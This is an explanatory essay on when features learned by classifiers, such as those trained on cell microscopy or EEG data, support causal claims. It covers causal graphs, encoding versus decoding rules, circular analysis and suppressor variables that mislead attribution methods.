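# When does a classifier's learned feature support a causal claim about the system it measures?

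## What a learned feature is and what people claim from it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a microscope image, to one of a set of categories. A deep classifier does this with a neural network, a stack of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. A learned feature is something the classifier came to use through training, without anyone specifying it in advance. It can be a pattern in the input, a unit inside the network, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units.

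Biologists train deep classifiers to separate drug-treated cells from untreated ones, or neurons with a mutation from neurons without it, and the classifiers often succeed where an expert sees no difference in the same images. The researchers then want to know what the difference is, and they may also want to claim that the drug produces it, that it makes the cells die, or that the classifier's output measures how sick a cell is. Those are causal claims about cells, but the evidence so far is about the classifier, which labels most of the images correctly.

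In a hypothetical experiment, a laboratory grows human cells in plates of 384 wells. It adds a drug dissolved in a solvent to half of the wells, and the solvent alone to the other half. A day later, a microscope photographs the cells one by one. The researchers train a classifier on images from some of the wells, each labelled "treated" or "untreated", and test it on images from the remaining wells. It labels 82 per cent of them correctly, although nobody in the laboratory can tell the two groups apart.

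In *Label-free detection of cellular drug responses by high-throughput bright-field imaging*, Kobayashi, Lei and colleagues (2017) treated human breast cancer cells with the anti-cancer drug paclitaxel. They photographed about 240,000 treated and untreated cells without staining them, and told the two apart with 92 per cent accuracy. Their classifier took a weighted sum of measurements that programmers had written by hand, so it was simpler than a deep network, which has to learn its own measurements from the pixels.

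### How training produces features

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the standard procedure in a review for *Nature*. The network contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them, which start at random values. An image goes in and a score for each category comes out. An objective function turns the scores into a single number, the error, which is small when the correct category has the high score. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight grew by a tiny amount. It moves every weight a small step the other way:

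new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

It repeats this on successive small batches of images until the average error stops falling. The researchers then measure accuracy on test images not used in training to check whether the network has done more than memorise its examples.

The labels in the plate experiment took no extra work, because the laboratory had written down which wells received the drug. Serrano, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, call such labels weak. The labels record what the laboratory did to a well, but the drug may have left many of the cells in it unchanged.

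The training procedure does not specify nuclei or membranes as features. In networks trained on photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to small arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects, and LeCun and colleagues stress that these features are "not designed by human engineers". Training keeps whatever lowers the error. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, make this exact by describing what a perfect classifier would compute. For one common objective function, it would compute P(treated | image), the share of treated cells among all cells that look like this one. That quantity depends only on how often images and labels occur together. If treated cells differ from untreated ones in three ways, one due to the drug and two due to accidents of handling, a perfect classifier uses all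 three, provided each adds information.

### Features without names

Older software for cell images computes a fixed list of named measurements, such as the area of the nucleus or the texture of one stain in the cytoplasm, the material between the nucleus and the outer membrane. A deep network also produces a list of numbers, but Serrano and colleagues describe them as "anonymous latent variables". Inspecting the units one at a time is not a reliable way to name them. Freiesleben and colleagues point to a single unit in an image network that responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Networks tend to spread a concept over many units and to use each unit for several concepts, and some training methods encourage this because it makes the network more robust. A weight or a unit therefore has no fixed counterpart in the world, unlike the slope in a simple regression.

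A classifier can succeed before anyone can describe what it has found. Lamiable, Champetier and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing invisible cell phenotypes with conditional generative modeling*, attribute people's failure to see such differences mainly to natural variation: two cells in the same well already look different, and this hides the smaller difference between conditions. In a hypothetical case, a drug enlarges the nucleus by 2 per cent on average, while nuclei vary from cell to cell with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. Someone who compares one treated cell with one untreated cell will find the larger nucleus in the treated one about 54 times in 100, barely better than chance. But with 10,000 cells in each group, the difference between the two averages is more than nine times its standard error. A network can also combine many such small differences.

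Lamiable and colleagues compared neurons grown from the cells of a Parkinson's patient. Some carried the patient's mutation, and in others gene editing had repaired it. The two sets of images looked the same, but a small network told them apart with 63 per cent accuracy on single images and 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers pooled the images from each well. Pooling can produce a jump this large. If the network had a 63 per cent chance of classifying each of 100 images correctly, independently of the others, the majority vote would be correct more than 99 per cent of the time. But pooling strengthens any signal that the images from a well share, whether it comes from the cells' genes or the well's history.

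Named measurements helped little with another of their data sets, which contained blood smears from uninfected people and from people whose malaria infections were too slight for parasites to be visible under the microscope. About half of 172 standard measurements differed significantly between the groups, but each difference was tiny, so none stood out as the explanation. The paper warns that a network's success on such images may depend on a bias or an experimental artefact.

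### Four claims

Someone in the laboratory now proposes a name for the feature. She thinks the treated cells have a grainier cytoplasm and that the classifier relies on it. The laboratory has kept the cells in culture and recorded which died over the next two days. Its researchers also suspect the drug damages mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. They could now make four claims.

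| Claim | General form | In the plate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model claim | Changing the feature in the input changes the classifier's output | Making the cytoplasm grainier in an image raises the "treated" score |
| Effect claim | A condition changes the feature in the system | The drug makes the cytoplasm grainier |
| Cause claim | Changing the feature in the system changes a later outcome | Making a living cell's cytoplasm grainier makes the cell likelier to die |
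| Measurement claim | The score varies because a particular property of the system varies | Some cells score higher because their mitochondria are more damaged |

A score that researchers use in the last of these ways, as a measurement, is a readout.

Any of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the treated wells lie mostly along the rim of the plate, where cells often grow differently, and that growth at the rim makes the cytoplasm grainy. Suppose also that the drug does nothing, graininess does no harm and the mitochondria are healthy everywhere. The classifier still uses graininess, and editing an image's graininess still changes its score, so only the model claim is true.

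A drug might instead cause graininess and also shrink the nucleus so consistently that graininess adds no information beyond nucleus size. The classifier may then learn to use only the nucleus. The effect claim is true, but editing the graininess in an image doesn't change the score. If graininess is harmless and the drug doesn't affect the mitochondria, the other claims on the list are false too.

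For the cause claim, graininess might come from protein clumps that kill cells but build up at the same rate with or without the drug. Grainy cells would then be equally common in both groups. Graininess would not help tell the groups apart, so the classifier would ignore the one thing in the image that matters for survival. The measurement claim does not need graininess. The drug may damage mitochondria more in some cells than in others, and the classifier may detect this from the shape of the mitochondria. Its score would then track the damage, while graininess would be a harmless trait unrelated to the drug and the classifier.

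Freiesleben and colleagues make a related distinction between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world. The model claim belongs to the audit, and the other three claims are about cells. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that researchers often know their analyses describe only the model, yet still imply that the results extend to the real system. They argue that without added assumptions, such analyses show only associations.

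Kobayashi and colleagues came close to a measurement claim when they proposed classification accuracy as an indicator of how much a drug had changed the cells. In cells treated for 24 hours, accuracy rose with the dose up to 1 micromolar, as the claim predicts, and then fell at 10 micromolar. They suggest that the large amount of solvent at the top dose may have caused the drop, in which case accuracy depended on something other than the drug.

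### Causal graphs

*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual formal definition of a cause. The notation do(X = x) means an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x from outside and leaves the rest of the system to respond. X is a cause of Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) depends on x. A causal graph has an arrow X → Y where X is a direct cause of Y, and no path of arrows leads back to its start.

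The graph also determines which variables carry information about which others. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X adds no information about Y, that is, P(Y | X, Z) = P(Y | Z). Conditioning on Z means comparing only cases with the same value of Z.

In the chain drug → mitochondrial damage → graininess, the drug and graininess correlate. The correlation disappears among cells with equal damage, because the drug affects graininess only through the damage. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the graph contains. If the graph omits the damage, the drug becomes a direct cause of graininess, although nothing in the cells has changed.

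A common cause also produces a correlation. Let the laboratory fill its plates row by row, so that position on the plate decides both which wells get the drug and how grainy the cells become: treatment ← position → graininess. Half of all cells are at the rim, where 90 per cent are grainy, and half are in the interior, where 10 per cent are. Of the treated cells 90 per cent are at the rim, and of the untreated ones 10 per cent. Then

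P(grainy | treated) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and for untreated cells the figure is 0.18. A classifier that calls every grainy cell "treated" is right 82 per cent of the time, with a drug that does nothing. New images from plates with the same layout will confirm the figure. The intervention gives another answer. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for this kind of graph, which averages over positions in their overall proportions:

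P(grainy | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

It is also 0.5 for do(untreated). The formula is correct only if position is the sole common cause, and Pearl notes that data on these three variables cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

A common cause can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Maddison's University of Toronto lecture *Phenomics* describes a culture in which the activity of two genes correlates negatively across all cells. The culture contains two cell types with different baseline levels, and within each type the correlation is positive. A researcher who trusted the pooled data would expect suppressing gene B to increase gene A's activity, but the activity would fall.

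A common effect, or collider, works the other way round, because its two causes are independent until someone conditions on it. Suppose half of the cells are weak from the start, a coin flip decides which cells get the drug, and a cell rounds up if it is weak, treated, or both (treatment → rounding ← weakness). Over all cells, treatment and weakness are independent. Among the rounded cells, half of the treated ones are weak, but all of the untreated ones are, since without the drug only weakness could have made them round up. Ruling out one cause makes the other more probable, so treatment and weakness are correlated among rounded cells. A laboratory that analysed only those cells could wrongly conclude that the drug strengthens cells.

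The coin toss in that example randomises the treatment, which removes every arrow into it because nothing about the well or its cells influences which wells get the drug. Weichwald and colleagues list three ways a condition and a feature can become dependent: the condition affects the feature, the feature affects the condition, or a common cause affects both. Randomising the condition excludes the last two. It does not prevent the dependence created by later selecting cells by a common effect, as with the rounded cells. It also does not establish whether graininess kills, because only the drug was randomly assigned.

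### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association, P(y | x), covers what one observation indicates about another, such as how likely it is that a cell received the drug, given how it looks. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), covers what would follow from an action, such as how grainy cells would become if someone gave them the drug. Counterfactuals cover what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a treated cell that died would have lived without the drug. Even a controlled experiment does not answer that by itself, because nobody can run the same cell again untreated. Information from one level does not in general settle questions at a higher one, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) credits the formal version of this result to Bareinboim and colleagues. Pearl places deep learning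 at the level of association, whatever objective function it uses, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still lists supervised learning there. The plate experiment complicates this slightly, because its labels record an action. When a coin flip determines which cells get the drug, P(grainy | treated) and P(grainy | do(treated)) are equal.

All four claims are about interventions, but each involves changing something different. Testing the model claim requires making the cytoplasm in an image grainier without changing anything else in the image, which may not be possible. The effect claim requires setting the drug, and asks whether graininess would still differ if the drug were the only difference between treated and untreated wells. The cause claim requires changing graininess in a living cell, and it is unclear what treatment could do that without also changing other things that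 affect whether the cell dies. For the score to measure mitochondrial damage, it has to change when the damage changes, but other things may change it too.

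## How the direction of the experiment limits the conclusion

In the plate experiment, the drug changes the cells, the cells determine the image, and the classifier works backward from the image to the drug. A classifier that used today's image to predict which cells will die tomorrow would instead follow the order of events. Weichwald and colleagues worked out which causal conclusions each arrangement supports. They wrote their rules for recordings of brain activity, but the rules rely only on the order of events and the dependences between variables, so they also apply to cells.

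### Encoding and decoding

An experiment is stimulus-based if the condition comes before the measured features, as when researchers play sounds to people and record their brain activity. It is response-based if the features come first, as when researchers record brain activity and then note which hand the person moves. A drug screen is stimulus-based, and predicting a cell's later fate from its image is response-based.

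Researchers can fit an encoding model or a decoding model in either design. An encoding model predicts the features from the condition, P(features | condition). A simple one predicts each cell's graininess as the average for its group, treated or untreated. A decoding model predicts the condition from the features, P(condition | features), as the classifier in the plate experiment does. In a response-based design, the outcome replaces the condition, so a decoding model predicts death from the image.

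A model works in the causal direction if it predicts an effect from its cause, and in the anti-causal direction if it predicts a cause from its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) gives the example of reading handwritten digits. The writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that infers the 7 from the image works in the anti-causal direction. Neuroscientists often call encoding models "forward" and decoding models "backward". *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* points out that these names are misleading when brain activity causes what is being decoded, such as a movement.

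The direction of the experiment matters even for prediction. Suppose a drug makes 60 per cent of cells grainy, and 20 per cent are grainy without it. These rates stay the same whatever share of the cells the laboratory treats, but the anti-causal probability, P(treated | grainy), changes with that share. It is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75 if the laboratory treats half of the cells, and 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25 if it treats one in ten.

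### Two meanings of "relevant"

Researchers use both kinds of model to pick out relevant features, but the word means something different in each. A feature is relevant in an encoding model if it depends on the condition, leaving all other features aside. It is relevant in a decoding model if it still carries information about the condition for someone who already has every other feature. With C for the condition, Xᵢ for the feature and "rest" for the other features:

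relevant in encoding: P(Xᵢ | C) ≠ P(Xᵢ)

relevant in decoding: P(C | Xᵢ, rest) ≠ P(C | rest)

A common test of relevance in decoding shuffles one feature's values among the samples and checks whether the classifier's accuracy falls.

Relevance in decoding resembles the model claim, but it describes what the best possible classifier would need. A trained network may use a feature that the other features make redundant, or fail to use one that would have helped.

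### From small graphs to rules

In the stimulus-based design, a coin flip decides which wells get the drug. Because of this randomisation, the feature cannot have caused the treatment, and nothing else can have caused both. A feature that is relevant in encoding, meaning that it depends on the drug, is therefore an effect of the drug. If graininess does not depend on the drug at all, it is not an effect of the drug.

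Decoding in the same design is less informative. Suppose that the drug makes cells grainier, that large cells are grainier anyway, and that the drug does not affect size:

drug → graininess ← size

If a small cell and a large cell are equally grainy, the small one is more likely to have been treated, because the large cell's size may explain its graininess. Size therefore helps the classifier and is relevant in decoding, even though the drug does not affect it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The opposite error is to overlook a real effect because it is irrelevant in decoding. In the chain drug → mitochondrial damage → graininess, graininess is an effect of the drug, but it is irrelevant in decoding if the image also shows the damage.

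In the response-based design, the laboratory photographs the cells and records the next day which have died. If the dead cells were grainier, death cannot have caused the graininess, because the photograph came first. Graininess may kill cells, or damage may cause both graininess and death. An encoding model cannot distinguish these explanations, because nobody randomised graininess. It can only rule out causes, since a feature that is statistically independent of the outcome is not a cause of it.

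A decoding model cannot even do that. In the chain swelling → leaking membrane → death, swelling is a cause of death, yet it adds nothing once the classifier has the leak. And in the graph

size → graininess ← hidden damage → death

graininess predicts death because it indicates damage that the image does not otherwise show, and size helps the classifier to interpret graininess. Both are relevant in decoding and neither is a cause.

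The table gives all sixteen rules, with the labels that Weichwald and colleagues use. The stimulus-based column assumes a randomised condition.

| Relevant in encoding? | Relevant in decoding? | Stimulus-based design | Response-based design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not tested | Effect of the condition (S1) | Inconclusive (R1) |
| No | Not tested | Not an effect (S2) | Not a cause of the outcome (R2) |
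| Not tested | Yes | Inconclusive (S3) | Inconclusive (R3) |
| Not tested | No | Inconclusive (S4) | Inconclusive (R4) |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect (S5) | Inconclusive (R5) |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect (S6) | Not a direct cause (R6) |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, provides context (S7) | Not a cause, provides context (R7) |
| No | No | Neither effect nor context (S8) | Neither cause nor context (R8) |

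As the lower half of the table shows, fitting both models to the same data lets researchers identify some of the drug's effects as indirect. A feature that the drug affects directly stays informative about the drug, whatever other features the classifier has. If the drug affects a feature that is irrelevant in decoding, the effect must therefore be indirect, meaning that the drug reaches the feature through other measured features.

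An effect that is relevant in both models is not necessarily direct. Suppose the drug damages mitochondria, the damage causes graininess, and both graininess and the drug itself make cells round up. Because rounding has both causes, a classifier with rounding among its inputs can use graininess to judge whether the drug was responsible for the rounding. Graininess is then relevant in both models, even though the drug causes it only indirectly, through mitochondrial damage.

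Weichwald and colleagues illustrate response-based designs with a review of emotional memory, which had proposed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. If so, amygdala activity should depend on later memory, but not among cases with equal hippocampal activity. If both predictions held, rule R6 would imply that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory. This would not confirm the proposal, because the data would look the same if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory.

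Features relevant only in decoding, like size in the example above, provide what the paper calls context. Earlier brain imaging researchers had called these features confounds and treated them as a problem with decoding. Weichwald and colleagues argue that they are informative, because each must either cause another measured feature or share a cause with one.

### Planning a movement

Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Eighteen men sat in front of a screen, where an empty scene was the cue to rest. After five seconds, two balls appeared, one at the position of the man's arm and one at a target, as the cue to plan a reach without starting it. The researchers excluded one man because muscle activity had contaminated his recordings, and separated the signals of the other 17 into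 six sources in the brain. In every trial, they measured the strength of the 8–14 hertz rhythm in each source during 1.5 seconds of rest and 1.5 seconds of planning. Each man contributed 444 to 498 samples.

The encoding analysis tested whether each source on its own depended on the instruction. The decoding analysis used all six sources to train a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees, to tell rest from planning. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 53 to 84 per cent. The analysis then shuffled one source at a time.

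All six sources were relevant in encoding, so the instruction affected all of them. Only two were relevant in decoding, one in the area for movement and touch and the other in the visual area. By rule S6, the other four are indirect effects, including some in regions that neuroscientists link to attention. At least one of the two relevant sources must be a direct effect, since otherwise the instruction could not have affected any of the six. This result requires both models, because the encoding model alone shows six effects but not their causal order, and the decoding model alone shows only that something in the recordings responds to the instruction.

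The finding of four indirect effects is weaker than the finding of six effects because it depends on tests that found no significant effect. The researchers combined the 17 men's results for each source and accepted a source as irrelevant if the combined p-value exceeded 0.10. One source passed with 0.126, although its individual p-value was below 0.05 in three of the men. The sources may also have carried overlapping information. In the man whose data the classifier decoded best, at 84 per cent, shuffling either of the two "relevant" sources made no significant difference.

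The condition also included more than an instruction to plan. Two balls appeared on the screen, and a visual area may respond to them whether or not the man plans anything. The computer, rather than the brain, set the condition, but rest always came before planning, so anything that changes with the time since the last movement would also differ between the phases. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the combined effect of everything that changed between the two phases, not about the effect of planning alone.

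### How the assumptions fail

The absence of a dependence between two variables rules out a causal arrow between them only if we assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph. Suppose a drug raises graininess by two standard deviations through one route and lowers it by two through another. The effects cancel, so graininess is statistically independent of the drug even though the drug affects it. Weichwald and colleagues reply that exact cancellation is vanishingly unlikely unless something in nature favours it. Many control mechanisms in living cells do favour it, because they hold a quantity steady when something disturbs it.

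Two routes can hide an effect even when they don't cancel exactly. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) lists near-violations of faithfulness among the practical obstacles. If the second route lowers graininess by 1.9 standard deviations, a difference of 0.1 remains. A laboratory would need roughly 1,600 independent cells in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level. With 200 cells per group, it would probably miss the difference and wrongly conclude from rule S2 that the drug has no effect on graininess.

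Features computed from the same image often violate faithfulness in another way. If nuclei are round, their area and diameter carry the same information, so each is irrelevant in decoding once the classifier has the other. Rule S6 would then classify both as indirect effects, even if the drug acts directly on nuclear size. The area of a nucleus also does not cause its diameter, whereas the sources in the EEG study are separate processes that could influence one another.

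Imprecise measurement has the opposite effect. Suppose the drug is coded as +1 or −1, damage is that number plus random noise, and graininess is damage plus more noise. Each noise term has a variance of 1. The drug and graininess correlate at 0.58, and adjusting for damage reduces this to zero, as it should in a chain. But if the image measures damage with further noise of the same variance, adjusting for this noisy measurement leaves a correlation of 0.32. Graininess then looks relevant in decoding, and the laboratory misses that the drug affects it only indirectly. Weichwald and Peters make the same point about brain recordings, where each sensor picks up a mixture of neighbouring signals.

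The tests for whether a feature is relevant have limits. A linear model detects only linear correlation, so it can miss a dependence in which both very high and very low values indicate treatment. Shuffling a feature also destroys its relation to the other features, and Weichwald and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are biased towards finding relevance. Most tests also assume independent samples, but samples from a volunteer who is getting tired are not independent, and neither are samples from cells that share a well.

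### Drug screens, patients and dying cells

In a drug screen with properly randomised wells, the way to establish the effect claim is to measure graininess and compare the groups. Showing that the classifier relies on graininess does not establish it, because the classifier is an anti-causal decoding model and rules S3 and S4 apply. If the classifier beats chance on new wells, the drug has changed something in the images, but this does not identify what. (Plate layouts often spoil the randomisation, and then even the encoding result is open to doubt.)

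A comparison of patients' cells with healthy people's cells isn't truly stimulus-based, because nobody assigned the disease, even though it came before the image. Age, for example, may affect both a person's risk of disease and the look of their cells. Relevance in encoding then means only that the feature is either an effect of the disease or shares a cause with it. The Parkinson's comparison by Lamiable and colleagues gives stronger support for a causal claim, because the experimenters used gene editing to control whether cells from one patient carried the mutation.

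With cell fate, the two models cannot show that a feature is a cause, either separately or together, even if the drug is randomised. Weichwald and Peters describe an equivalent case in which researchers randomise alcohol and want to know whether one brain region drives another. The rival graphs predict the same results for every assignment of alcohol, so researchers can distinguish the graphs only by intervening on the regions themselves. Likewise, the laboratory would have to change the cells' graininess to test whether it is a cause.

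The response-based rules also require that the outcome really comes later. A cell recorded as dead on Tuesday may have begun to die before its photograph on Monday, and the feature may be part of dying. Weichwald and Peters give a small model that shows how badly prediction can mislead in this situation. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, and Y produces a symptom X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = 10Y + noise

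If every variable's noise has variance 1, the best prediction of Y from X₁ and X₂ is (X₁ + 10X₂) / 101. The symptom, X₂, has nearly all of the weight, but suppressing it would not change Y.

### When the feature is learned

Weichwald and colleagues assume a fixed list of features. A deep classifier learns its features during training, using the labels, which adds a source of error that measurements chosen in advance don't have. If a network has 1,000 units that respond only to noise, about 50 will differ between treated and untreated images at the 5 per cent level. A researcher who picks those 50 and tests them again on the same images will find that all 50 differ.

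Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the resulting error can be. People in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the data to select the small volumes of brain whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the task with more than 90 per cent accuracy. They repeated the analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected the volumes without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant.

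The separate test runs gave no protection, because the selection had already used them. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis with this flaw in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they did not think all of those papers' main claims were wrong. The same flaw occurs in microscopy if a laboratory uses all its plates to choose which of a network's units to study and splits the plates afterwards.

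Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) identify a further problem in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, one that would remain even without overfitting. In their example, four people each write a short text, some after receiving a message. Persons 1 and 2 write about a candidate's morals if they receive the message and about taxes if they don't. Persons 3 and 4 write about polarisation with the message and immigration without it. If random assignment gives the message to persons 1 and 2, the researcher sees texts on morals and immigration and builds a measure with those two categories. If persons 3 and 4 receive it instead, the categories are taxes and polarisation. Because the categories depend on who received the message, one person's measured response depends on other people's assignments, which the standard theory of randomised experiments assumes does not happen.

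Their remedy is to divide the sample at random, develop the measure on one part, and freeze it before looking at the other. Researchers may revise and rename the measure freely on the training part, but they use the test part only once, to estimate the effect. Even routine data preparation has to leave the test part out. In the plate experiment, the laboratory would train the network on some of the wells and then compare the average score of treated and untreated wells among the rest. That comparison tests whether the score, treated as a single feature, depends on the drug. It is therefore an encoding test, although the score comes from a decoding model, and rule S1 applies because the wells are randomised. Weichwald and colleagues make a similar observation about a popular brain-imaging method that trains a classifier on one small region at a time. The method tests whether the region as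 a whole depends on the condition, so it supports the same conclusions as an encoding model.

The drug then has an effect on the score, but the score is a function of the image, and the image depends on more than the cell:

drug → cell → image ← stain and optics

Suppose a drug makes cells round up, so that parts of them leave the microscope's plane of focus, and the classifier learns to use the resulting blur. The drug does cause the blur, and the result will hold up in new wells, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret the blur as a smoother cytoplasm. A drug that glowed faintly under the microscope's lamp could change the classifier's score without changing the cell.

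Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Outcomes*, turn the learned score itself into the target of a causal analysis. For any score g between 0 and 1, they define the treatment's effect as

θ(g) = E[g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0))]

where Y(1) is the image a sample would give with the treatment and Y(0) the image it would give without it. They then search for the score with the largest effect. With no limit on its form, the best score is 1 for every image that the treatment makes more likely and 0 for every image that it makes less likely. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of treated and untreated samples from a randomised experiment would draw the same line.

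In one test, Wibisono and Wang used simulated images of stained cells and a treatment designed to change the blur. Test images with scores below 0.2 had an average blur level of 10.0, and those with scores above 0.8 had an average of 34.6. The method found what the treatment had changed, which was a property of the picture. Wibisono and Wang call the method exploratory because people name attributes such as "blur" afterwards by looking at high- and low-scoring examples. The causal result applies to the whole score. An attribute that the treatment hardly changes can still contribute to the score if it correlates with one that the treatment changes a lot.

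A photograph of a cell does not cause the cell's death, so a feature of the photograph can at most indicate a property of the cell that does. An image feature can itself be a cause if the outcome is a person's or a program's reaction to the image. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) treats images as causes in this sense, and examines which visual properties of simulated microscope images are associated with higher outcomes, such as a quality-control score. Sharpening the image could change that score.

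Changing a score that mixes several properties of the cell may not be a well-defined intervention. Weichwald and Peters illustrate this with total cholesterol, which adds together one kind that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. Raising total cholesterol by ten points has no definite effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which kind goes up. A classifier's score that rises with both graininess and nuclear size has the same problem if one of them harms the cell and the other protects it.

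## Why a classifier can rely on something unrelated to its target

In the earlier example, cell size helped the classifier even though the drug did not affect cell size. Such an input is called a suppressor variable, and it can receive more weight than the input that carries the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues showed this with a two-input problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Later papers have used the same problem to test methods for explaining classifiers.

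### A bright cell and a flickering lamp

Suppose the drug makes cells brighter and the microscope's lamp flickers. Input 1 is the brightness of a cell, and input 2 is the brightness of the empty area beside it. The target is +1 for treated cells and −1 for untreated ones, in equal numbers:

input 1 = target + noise 1

input 2 = noise 2

Noise 1 and noise 2 are normally distributed, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5. Both are independent of the target, but they correlate at 0.8 because the lamp affects both. Input 2 contains no information about the drug, so a classifier given only input 2 would be right half the time.

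A classifier that has only input 1 does best by calling positive values "treated". It makes a mistake when noise 1 shifts the input by more than 1 in the wrong direction. Noise 1 has a standard deviation of √0.8 ≈ 0.894, so the classifier is right 87 per cent of the time.

Input 2 helps because it indicates how bright the lamp was. The covariance of the two noises is 0.8 × √0.8 × √0.5 = 0.506, and the best estimate of noise 1 is therefore 0.506 / 0.5 = 1.012 times input 2. Subtracting this estimate gives

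score = input 1 − 1.012 × input 2 = target + remaining noise

The remaining noise has a variance of 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288 and a standard deviation of 0.537. Accuracy rises to 97 per cent, the best any classifier can achieve with these inputs.

Only the ratio of the weights affects the decision, so researchers often scale them so that their squares add up to 1. The weights are then 0.70 for the cell and −0.71 for the background. Someone who took their sizes as a measure of importance would conclude that the empty background matters slightly more than the cell.

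The size of the problem depends on how strongly the noises are correlated. If the correlation were only 0.2, the background's weight would be −0.25 and accuracy would stay at 87 per cent. In a laboratory where the two noises had the same variances but were independent, the subtraction would add noise instead of removing it. The trained classifier would then be right only 81 per cent of the time, less often than it would be without input 2.

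### From weights to patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a correction for linear models, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. The result, called the pattern, gives the covariance of each input with the classifier's score. Here the variance of input 1 is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, because it includes the target, so the pattern is

input 1: 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

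input 2: 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

The background drops out. In the terms of the earlier rules, the pattern turns a decoding model into an encoding model.

The covariance of input 2 with the score is zero only if the classifier has learned to subtract the right amount of input 2. If it had learned input 1 − 0.5 × input 2, the covariance would be 0.506 − 0.25 = 0.256, and the background would reappear in the pattern. Many training programs penalise large weights, which can leave some background in the pattern in this way.

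The method also models each input as a multiple of the score plus noise that is uncorrelated with the score, so it would miss a drug that made some cells brighter and others darker without changing the average. A non-zero pattern shows only an association. If the laboratory had photographed the treated plates under a brighter lamp, the background would have a non-zero pattern even though the drug did not affect it.

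### Which explanations pick up suppressors

Few people interpret a deep network by reading its weights. They use attribution methods, which give each input a number for its importance to the classifier. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that people who use these numbers to check a model, make a discovery or choose a treatment assume what they call the statistical association property:

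the method marks input j as important ⇒ input j and the target are statistically dependent

They regard this as necessary for those purposes but not sufficient, since a dependence may come from a confounder. Many popular methods do not meet even this condition. The table shows the results of six of them on the two-input classifier, for an image with a bright cell (input 1 = 1) and a dark background (input 2 = −1).

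| Method | What it computes | Result for inputs 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per unit change in each input | 0.70 and −0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Shares of the output, passed back through the network layer by layer | Follows the weights, 0.70 and −0.71 |
| LIME | Weights of a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs around one image | Proportional to 0.70 and −0.71 |
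| Integrated gradients | Gradients added up along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the image | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| SHAP | Average change in the expected score when an input's value becomes known | 0.70 and 0.71 |
| Counterfactual explanation | Smallest change to the image that reaches the decision boundary | Input 1 falls by 0.99, input 2 rises by 1.01 |

All six give the background at least as much importance as the cell. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general results for this problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. They found that a few methods, including the pattern, do give input 2 an importance of zero. These methods all use the correlations in the training data, whereas most of the others examine only the classifier.

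Researchers often check an attribution method by shuffling or removing the inputs it marks as important, but this check has the same weakness. Shuffling input 2 among the images lowers accuracy from 97 to 81 per cent, so a method that highlights the background passes the check. Choosing a simpler classifier does not help either, because the best classifier in this example is already linear.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023). A disease raises the level of a marker in the blood. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. A good classifier uses the patient's sex to correct for the normal level. Sex is then a suppressor, a variable that improves the prediction although it is unrelated to the disease. If an attribution method lists sex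 as important, a clinician may conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Wilming and colleagues also tested attribution methods on small artificial images, where they chose which pixels differed between the classes. Most of the methods could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

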